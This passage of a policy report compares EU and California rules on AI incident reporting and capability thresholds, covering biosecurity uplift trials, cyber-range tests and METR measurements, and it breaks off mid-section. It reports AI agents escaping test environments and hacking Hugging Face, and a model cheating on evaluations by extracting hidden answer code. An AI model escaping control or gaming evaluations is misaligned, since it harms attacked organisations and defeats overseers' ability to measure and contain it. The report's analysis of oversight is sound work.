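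The Code also counts serious harm to mental as well as physical health, while SB 53 leaves open whether mental harm counts. The Code gives no figure for serious harm to property, so a company whose model wipes €50,000 of a small firm's data cannot tell from the Code whether to report the incident. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered.

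Later guidance has done little to clarify the definition. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and expressly excludes models with systemic risk. A template for reports on those models followed in November 2025, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a set of fields based on the Code's list of information.

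The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cyber breaches, but the act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them, and under the Code the act's definition prevails if the two conflict. If spies copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the company could argue that no serious incident has occurred. The Commission could answer that the theft is serious harm to property, or that the Code's drafters would not have set a deadline for something nobody has to report. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack under the act, but that future incidents may not be reportable.

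### One cyberattack under both systems

Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write ransomware and attacks a group of hospitals, approving each step itself. Three patients die because doctors cannot see their records, and the attack costs €400 million. The model's developer has signed the European Code and is also a large frontier developer under SB 53.

The Code names cyber offence as a risk, so the developer should have considered such attacks before releasing the model. It might have tested how well the model writes malware, placed the result in a tier and decided that its safeguards made the risk acceptable. The attack would give the developer a reason to revisit that decision, but it would not prove that the decision broke the rules.

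If police tell the developer on 20 March that the gang used its model, the developer must report the deaths by 30 March and the cyber breach by 25 March. The deadline would be 22 March if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. Hospitals can be critical infrastructure, but if they restore their systems within a week, the disruption was probably not irreversible.

The attack is far below SB 53's casualty threshold. At $1.17 to the euro, it cost about $470 million, less than half the damage floor even if all of that counts as property loss. It also falls outside SB 53's cyberattack provision because the gang supervised it. Nobody stole the model, and it did not escape control or deceive its developer, so the developer has nothing to report.

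Changing the facts shows how little the American result depends on size alone:

| Version of the attack | SB 53 | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Gang in charge, 3 deaths, €400 million | Below the floor, no report | Report within 5 days, possibly 2 |
| Gang in charge, 60 deaths | Enough deaths, but outside the cyberattack route, no report | Same |
| Model escapes control and attacks alone, 3 deaths | Below the floor, but report within 15 days as a loss of control | Same |
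| Model attacks alone, no deaths, $1.2 billion of property destroyed | Above the floor, report within 15 days | Same |

The European deadlines are the same in all four versions, so they do not distinguish 60 deaths from three. However, the report must contain more detail for a more severe incident.

### Breadth against precision

The European approach is better for incident reporting. Officials would learn about the hospital attack while it was still small enough to serve as a warning, and "the death of a person" is a more precise test than "serious injury" to more than 50 people. The main drawback is extra reports, including some about deaths in which the model played a minor part, because indirect involvement is enough to require a report.

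A broad definition of harm causes more problems before a model is released. A company that must consider nuclear weapons, privacy and the environment could lose the narrow focus that supporters of a high damage floor want. The Code limits this risk by requiring effort in proportion to the potential harm, but the company and the Commission may disagree about what is proportionate.

The lack of a figure also makes it harder to challenge a company's decision. If a developer calls a risk acceptable, the Commission has to dispute its reasoning and cannot simply point to a death threshold that the developer ignored. SB 53 has such a threshold, but before a disaster the state's lawyers would struggle to show whether a risk was above or below it. The American figures are most useful afterwards, when officials can count the victims. Before releasing a model, a European company at least has to compare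 it with something it can measure.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 29 August its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned the safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring of models. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate a model itself.

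OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's breaches before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. Citing unnamed sources, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

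The European Commission's guidance *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers who inside a company should manage systemic risk. It does not clarify how severe a harm must be.

Any case against Anthropic and OpenAI may depend first on whether the act applied. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that this exempts models still in testing. A Commission official interpreted the exemption more narrowly in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, saying that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

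The official's interpretation fits the act's purpose, since an escaped model can do as much damage as a released one. It fits the wording less well, because the act treats reaching the market as commercial supply, and a model that escapes from a test has not been supplied commercially. The Commission would have a stronger case if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale, or if there was evidence that the company had neglected the risk assessment required for its released models.

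## How developers turn the legal definition into capability thresholds

California's legislature defined a catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, but it let large developers decide how capable a model must be before it could contribute to one. Developers have mostly set these thresholds by describing what a model can do. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is whether a model can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. That threshold includes no casualty count, and OpenAI uses it in two documents whose definitions of severe harm set casualty counts that differ by a factor of about 40.

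### From a testing duty to a threshold duty

SB 1047 also let developers choose their own tests, but it set standards for the plan they wrote. Under the text the California Legislature passed, a developer had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had met them. The testing had to cover modified versions of the model as well as the original, and directly address the legal question of unreasonable risk.

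SB 53 requires less. In AGORA's copy, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" defining and assessing thresholds for capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material possibility of harm, so the developer is looking for capabilities that might create that possibility and doesn't have to conclude that a disaster is likely. A threshold that a model reaches only once it can help kill thousands of people would therefore seem too high, but the act has no test for when a threshold is too high.

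Thresholds entered SB 53 late. The version that reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025 required developers to describe their testing procedures but didn't mention thresholds. Committee staff thought the bill left out something companies already considered important, and cited two examples from the governor's working group report. Google had written that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Staff also argued that outside experts could test a model against a published threshold and check whether the company's report was accurate.

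Senator Wiener accepted amendments to the bill that would have required a developer to publish its thresholds, how it assessed them and what it would do on reaching each one. The developer would also have had to state in its report on each new model whether the model had reached a threshold. When a model first reached certain thresholds, the developer would have had to tell the Attorney General within 15 days, even if nobody had been hurt.

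The July bill also had a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" with no minimum harm attached. A developer could have set a threshold for one of them based only on what the model could do, without estimating deaths or damage. But the list was too broad, because it included assisting in a cyberattack, which almost any competent coding model can do by tidying up a hacker's script.

By September, legislators had merged the dangerous capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this change among the concessions to the bill's opponents. A capability now matters under the act only if it could lead to harm above the floor. The merger solved the problem of breadth but made the threshold depend on an estimate of harm that no capability test provides.

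The same round of changes removed the duties to report a first crossing and to explain how far outsiders could reproduce the company's assessments. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold. Under the removed reporting duty, it would have had to report this no later than 16 September. As enacted, SB 53 requires only a summary of the risk assessment and its results in the public report that accompanies a new model.

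A sensible objection to the deleted duty was that it might have encouraged developers to set fewer thresholds and place them higher, because a company with nine finely graded thresholds would have filed more reports than a company with two. A legislature could reduce that incentive by requiring a minimum set of thresholds, but California's never did.

### Two definitions of severe harm at OpenAI

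OpenAI wrote its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a voluntary policy, and the current thresholds date from April 2025. Under this policy, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. In May 2026, OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and its public safety summary under the European Code of Practice. That document uses lower figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or loss.

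If "thousands" starts at 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at $200 billion, the voluntary definition's threshold is about 40 times the legal floor for casualties and 200 times the floor for damage. The Tokyo sarin attack, with 54 critical or severe cases, would fall far below the voluntary threshold, and so would NotPetya, even at the White House's estimate of more than $10 billion.

In its newer document, OpenAI also slightly misstates SB 53's casualty threshold, referring to more than 50 "fatalities" and omitting the serious injuries that the act also counts. This probably doesn't narrow the company's legal duties, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and states elsewhere that it means catastrophic risks as the act defines them. But an employee relying on the shorter phrase could overlook an attack that mainly injures people.

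One might expect the much lower harm figure to come with lower capability thresholds. For weapons and cyberattacks, however, the main thresholds in the two documents are nearly identical:

| Ability | Voluntary framework | SB 53 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful help for a novice making a known biological or chemical threat | High | Tier 2 |
| Help for an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention | Critical | Tier 3 |
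| Automating attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | High | Tier 2 |
| Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carrying out a novel attack from a high-level goal | Critical | Tier 3 |

For weapons, developers can reasonably use one capability threshold for both harm figures. A novice who learns to make a nerve agent might injure 60 people or 6,000, depending on the amount, the place and the weather. The novice needs much the same ability in both cases, so a developer concerned about the smaller attack would watch for the same warning signs as one concerned about the larger.

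The argument is weaker for cyberattacks. A model that can wipe $1.5 billion of data at one badly protected company may be far less capable than one that can cause $200 billion of damage across an economy. If OpenAI had derived its thresholds from the harm figures, a 200-fold difference in dollars would probably have made the cyber tiers differ somewhat. The tiers match closely, which suggests that OpenAI started from recognisable jumps in ability and added the legal figures afterwards.

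An outsider therefore can't infer from the thresholds how much harm OpenAI considers tolerable, or use the $1 billion figure to check whether a tier starts in the right place, though the thresholds could still be sound.

The gap matters less because the voluntary framework is not the only one. Under that framework, OpenAI closely tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm. The harm must also be measurable through tests, impossible to achieve in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A capability that could help kill 500 people, but not thousands, would fail the severity condition, but SB 53 would still require the company to consider it. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks get enough attention, and that its other safety measures cover smaller harms.

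The law and the thresholds also differ on radiological weapons. SB 53 lists them alongside chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI's Tier 2 covers help for novices only with biological and chemical threats. OpenAI gives good reasons for not fully testing nuclear weapons design, including classified information and the difficulty of obtaining fissile material. Those reasons apply less well to a dirty bomb, which uses an ordinary explosive, not a nuclear chain reaction, to spread radioactive material. OpenAI says it will keep developing its account of nuclear and radiological risks.

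### Which promises California can enforce

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the act. OpenAI has one framework for this purpose and a separate voluntary one. In the voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. The section on safety measures in its SB 53 framework has a weaker rule, under which OpenAI won't deploy a model without further safeguards if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

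California's Attorney General could try to enforce the stronger promise by pointing out that OpenAI says the two documents together explain its practices. OpenAI could reply, probably successfully, that it named only one of them as its legal framework and wrote the other partly to go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) drew the same distinction when it announced the newer document.

The voluntary promises can still have legal consequences. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. If OpenAI claimed to have halted development when it hadn't, the Attorney General could act on the false claim without proving that the voluntary framework was binding.

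### From a score to a verdict

OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. These are scores that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold, but they don't establish that it has. The main text of OpenAI's voluntary framework doesn't disclose the scores.

The process has several steps:

1. Evaluators test a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous questions, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it.
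2. They compare the results with the preset levels and write a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior OpenAI staff.
3. The group decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model or a laboratory study.
4. If the model has crossed it, the group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which takes the final decision. A committee of the board oversees the process.

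Suppose OpenAI used the imaginary virology test and set its warning level at 40%, the average score of working virologists. A model that scored 20% would probably need no further testing, because it can't solve, on paper, problems that a real weapons project would involve. A model that scored 75% would need further testing, because it might be able to guide a novice through the work or might only be good at written exams.

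OpenAI recognises that some of its tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a high score can't establish that it has. The company also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, since users may later find better ways to get results from the same model. In some cases it has treated a model as having crossed a threshold only because it couldn't rule that out.

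This is a cautious way to use a score, but the final decision is what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", so two honest groups could disagree about the same 75%. An outsider who knew the score would still not know how much weight the group gave it.

### How other developers define their thresholds

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, described catastrophic risk in almost the same terms as OpenAI's voluntary framework, with examples of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 used much lower figures. It focused on events with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, close to the thresholds then in the California and New York bills.

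Google DeepMind and Meta described severe harm without such numbers. California's committee staff quoted a Google threshold that a model would reach if it helped with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut the overall cost or resources needed by a factor of ten or more. In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic scenarios and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry one out.

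The table compares one threshold from each company. Developers revise these documents often, so later versions may differ.

| Developer | Size of harm | Example of a threshold | Main evidence | Score fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 and 2026 | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars; more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in the SB 53 framework | Meaningful help for a novice making a known weapon | Automated tests, then expert studies | Warning levels only |
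| Anthropic, 2026 | No casualty figure in its weapons thresholds | Significant help for people with basic technical training making a known weapon | Automated tests, expert testing and trials with people | No single deciding score |
| Google DeepMind, early 2025 | No casualty figure | A tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact cyberattacks | Early-warning tests | Warning levels only |
| Meta, February 2025 | No casualty figure | A model that uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Threat scenarios and expert testing | No |
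| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion | Answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Tests of refusals | Yes |

xAI's rule is the only one in the table with a published pass mark, but the mark measures something different. It concerns how often the model answers dangerous requests, not how useful its answers would be. A very capable model that usually refuses would pass, while a weak model that answers everything would fail.

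The rule also permits more leakage than it may appear to. A model that answers 4% of restricted requests is below the 5% limit, but if each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, a person who tried 20 times would have a 56% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may refuse the same request every time, but attackers can also learn from each refusal. A fixed score makes compliance easy to check, but it doesn't show that the limit is in the right place.

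Google's threshold comes closest to measuring what a model adds. If a model cuts the cost of an attack from $1 million to $100,000, the cost has fallen by the required factor of ten. The total damage depends on how attackers respond, which the threshold doesn't specify. One attacker could simply save money, or there could be ten times as many attacks.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company nevertheless paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It had already begun to isolate test environments, restrict network access and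 strengthen protection of model weights. It also planned to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model.

OpenAI made the designation on 1 September, after further tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and could develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

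OpenAI's stated reason for the designation is Astra's skill, with no estimate of casualties or dollar losses. Its voluntary framework has no such estimate for this threshold either. There, OpenAI describes the danger as a possible "catastrophe" if someone hacked military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI does give a rough scale of harm for its Critical threshold in biology, warning that a new biological agent could cause millions of deaths.

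OpenAI would have had difficulty putting a credible dollar figure on the damage Astra could cause. The same ability could expose a flaw in software that 40 companies use or in software that runs on a billion phones. Damage would also depend on how quickly the owners repaired the flaw and whether an attacker could get past OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that the ability was dangerous without knowing any of those facts.

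The designation is strong evidence that Astra "could pose" a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but OpenAI's Critical threshold doesn't exactly match the law's definition. A model can meet the threshold by carrying out a novel attack after a person gives it only a high-level goal. A court might find that setting the goal was meaningful human intervention, which would exclude the attack from SB 53's cyberattack provision.

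The timing also shows a weakness in the promise to halt development. In April 2025, OpenAI had not specified the safeguards that a Critical model would need, so its framework called for a halt until it did. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the document in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that partly dated from 2023.

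OpenAI published the designation on 1 September together with the safeguards it required for Critical capabilities. The condition for a halt therefore seems to have ended at about the same time as OpenAI officially recognised that a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI had already paused a significant amount of work, including two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour. But it based those pauses on its own preliminary judgment, and it could decide for itself which safeguards were enough to resume.

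OpenAI had announced that its rules needed an update more than a year before it rewrote them, and it tightened security before it was sure Astra had crossed the threshold. Both facts are a fair answer to anyone who suspects OpenAI of rewriting the rules when they became inconvenient. The threshold affected how OpenAI handled Astra, but no outsider had the power to decide whether the new safeguards met the company's original commitment.

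### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for giving people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It found that the model had not reached CB-2, which concerns helping more capable groups with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

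Both thresholds also describe categories of ability rather than forecast casualties. The comparison with COVID-19 indicates the rough scale of harm for CB-2, which is many thousands of times above SB 53's floor. A developer could correctly find that a model had not reached CB-2 even if the model could help someone kill 5,000 people with a known agent.

CB-1 is therefore the more important threshold for the American laws. A known nerve agent can injure more than 50 people, as the Tokyo attack demonstrated, so a group doesn't need to invent a new weapon to exceed the floor. The CB-1 finding suggests that Opus 5.5 could pose a catastrophic risk even though it had "not crossed" the higher threshold. The remaining risk also depends on Anthropic's safeguards.

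The Astra and Opus 5.5 decisions are hard to compare for the same reason. OpenAI placed Astra at its top level for cyberattacks, while Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at the lower of two levels for weapons. Astra's higher placement doesn't mean it could cause more deaths, because a chemical attack with known materials could easily kill more people than an extremely sophisticated data theft.

### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

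AI companies have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks, according to the governor's working group, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. Developers can also change a test within weeks. If California had written a virology test into SB 53 with a pass mark of 75%, every leading model might have exceeded that mark before the legislature could replace the test, and developers might have trained their models on the questions.

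A single statutory threshold could also fit some products badly, because the same test score might justify different precautions depending on how a company releases its model. If anyone can download the model, the company has to consider what users could do after removing the safeguards. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can monitor users and cut off access.

The Astra decision gives this side some support. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, which a simple pass mark might not have required. If a law had set the mark at 80% and Astra had scored 78% on an incomplete set of tests, the company could have complied without doing anything.

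### The case against

Committee staff justified independent audits in SB 53 by comparing self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Legislators later dropped the audits from the bill. The Illinois audits won't fill this gap, because they don't assess whether a developer's thresholds are low enough.

Competition adds to the problem because OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protections. Fortune (2025) fairly described this as a willingness to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, but OpenAI attached conditions. It must rigorously confirm the rival's release, find that adjusting its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

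The conditions make a race to the bottom less likely but still possible. If the least careful company releases a model with almost no safeguards, a competitor could weaken its own safeguards considerably and still be more protective. The requirement about overall risk limits this better, but OpenAI would assess that risk itself.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021, rather than against the previous year's model. This helps protect against another kind of drift. If five successive models were each 20% more helpful than the one before, the last would be about two and a half times as helpful as the starting point. A company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a large enough jump to cross a threshold.

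The objections apply most strongly to secrecy, which a legislature could address without writing the tests itself. California could let developers choose their own thresholds but require them to publish each warning level before testing, then the score and their reasons for deciding whether the model crossed the threshold. Developers could still withhold dangerous questions and act on scores below the warning level. If a model scored 75% when the warning level was 40%, and the company decided it had not crossed the threshold, outsiders could at least see that decision and challenge it.

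## Whether a test score predicts real-world effect

Published scores would help outsiders judge a model's danger only if a high score in the test goes with a greater ability to cause harm outside it. Researchers have four main kinds of evidence on that connection, listed here from least to most realistic:

| Evidence | What researchers observe | What they can't observe |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Whether a model answers written problems correctly | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
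| Simulated task | Whether a model finishes a whole job, such as breaking into a network built for the test | How real defenders would respond |
| Human uplift trial | How much better people do with a model than similar people without it | How a determined criminal with more time would do |
| Observed event | What a model did, or helped someone do, in the real world | What would have happened without the model |

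More realistic tests are slower and harder to repeat. A developer can run a question set on a new model in an afternoon, but a laboratory trial takes months.

### Virology questions

The Virology Capabilities Test, a real counterpart to the imaginary virology test, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model originally scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model beat 94% of the virologists.

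The virologists' score is low partly because each question lists four to ten statements and requires identifying all the true ones. If a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each correctly 80% of the time, she will get the question right only 21% of the time. A model that judges each statement correctly 89% of the time would get it right 44% of the time. Under those assumptions, a model could double the experts' score while being only moderately more reliable on each statement.

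Developers also don't always use the whole test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves out 172 of the 279 questions because they require images. Experts scored 21.1% on the remaining text-only questions, so these aren't obviously easier than the full test. But a score on them can't show whether a model would recognise a dying cell culture from a beginner's photograph.

Many older tests no longer distinguish between the leading models. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in biology benchmarks are no longer informative and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks.

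### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a summer 2025 trial of whether AI models help beginners do physical laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

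The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus not known to cause disease, and measuring RNA. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The main outcome was completing the three middle tasks, which together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence.

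| Outcome | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Forecast for the three core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main outcome. Because so few people succeeded, the 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

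The AI group's most promising task was cell culture, where it succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but met it among those who attended at least 35 sessions. The second comparison deserves some caution because it excludes 25 people and is one of several the researchers made.

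Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI access makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If beginners with only the internet had a 20% chance of success at a task, those with AI would have about a 28% chance, with an interval of 15% to 52%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

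The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, so beginners with AI probably got further before they failed. But this is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who fails an early step can't complete the later ones, and a small early lead carries through.

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it was too small to show that AI doesn't help. Its designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and the specialists and experienced forecasters in the table also predicted far more successes than occurred. At the success rates the researchers observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

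### The same generation of models on a screen

Zhang and colleagues studied beginners who worked only on computers, mostly with models from the same period, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Across eight sets of biology tasks, beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Expert scores were available for four of the sets, and beginners with AI scored higher than the experts on three of them.

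The study was much less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten people did all the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI, while another 47 did the programming tasks, typically one each. A few participants found test questions online. The fourfold figure is also an increase in accuracy, not in completed laboratory work, so the two ratios are only roughly comparable.

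Even so, the gap between fourfold and 1.4-fold is large, and other evidence points the same way. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the lab.

Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Some of the skill is also manual and visual. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so extra use alone wouldn't have closed the gap.

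Zhang and colleagues found something similar in on-screen tasks. Models working alone often outperformed beginners using them, which means some beginners rejected good advice or failed to get it.

### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research organisation, later reviewed the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrates on the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a supply and then join them at the bench.

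In the AI group, 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 41%. The original records showed 12 successes among the 56 people who had requested the right pieces, a rate of 21%, which made practical skill seem to be the main obstacle. But many of those 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those instead.

The distinction matters for later models because a better model can avoid giving wrong answers but can't make someone's hands steadier. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that these models cope better with badly written questions. The researchers expect that new trials could find greater uplift.

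Their reanalysis can't show how much greater. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more capable in general, so the others might not have matched their 41% success rate even with better advice. And 17 of those 29 still failed.

Newer models also have weaknesses that a question set can hide. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects, stopped at the point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. (The criteria reflect what the laboratory actually decided, which may not have been the only good choice.)

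Exam writers pick out the relevant facts in advance, but someone working in a lab has to find them among failed experiments and ambiguous images. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* gives a similar reason for building a new benchmark from raw experimental data. A model's virology score is therefore likely to be a better guide to how much it helps people who can describe a problem well than to how much it helps complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests the same about people with basic university training in biology, the group that Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it provides little evidence about this group.

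### Simulated network attacks

Cyber evaluations can resemble real attacks more closely, because both the attack and its target are software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours.

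AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts.

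Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions were equally good, with a success rate of about 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The two scores alone don't prove that the later version was better, but it probably was, since it also completed a second range that the earlier one had failed.

The range was also easier than many real targets. It had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

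AISI's next major result reduced that uncertainty. It came from the Zero Energy range, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

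Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test still differed from a real attack. The network's computers had automated protection, but no security team or AI system responded to the intrusion, and AISI had turned off one Windows security feature for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected systems from the start, so they skipped part of the break-in.

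Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The lack of defenders in the test is little reassurance for a company with old, unpatched servers and no overnight monitoring.

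Some evidence also comes from real systems. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's research platform. They found several real faults, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI's engineers directed the work, so it doesn't measure what the models could have done alone.

In the July attack on Hugging Face, agents acted without direction against a working company. The attack is the strongest evidence that skill in cyber tests can carry over to real targets, but a success rate can't be calculated from a single break-in, because nobody knows how many similar companies the same agents would have failed to enter.

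### Eleven hours or 270

A score can change greatly even if the model doesn't. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human needs, that a model completes in half its attempts. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

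METR got three different results, depending on how it treated those attempts:

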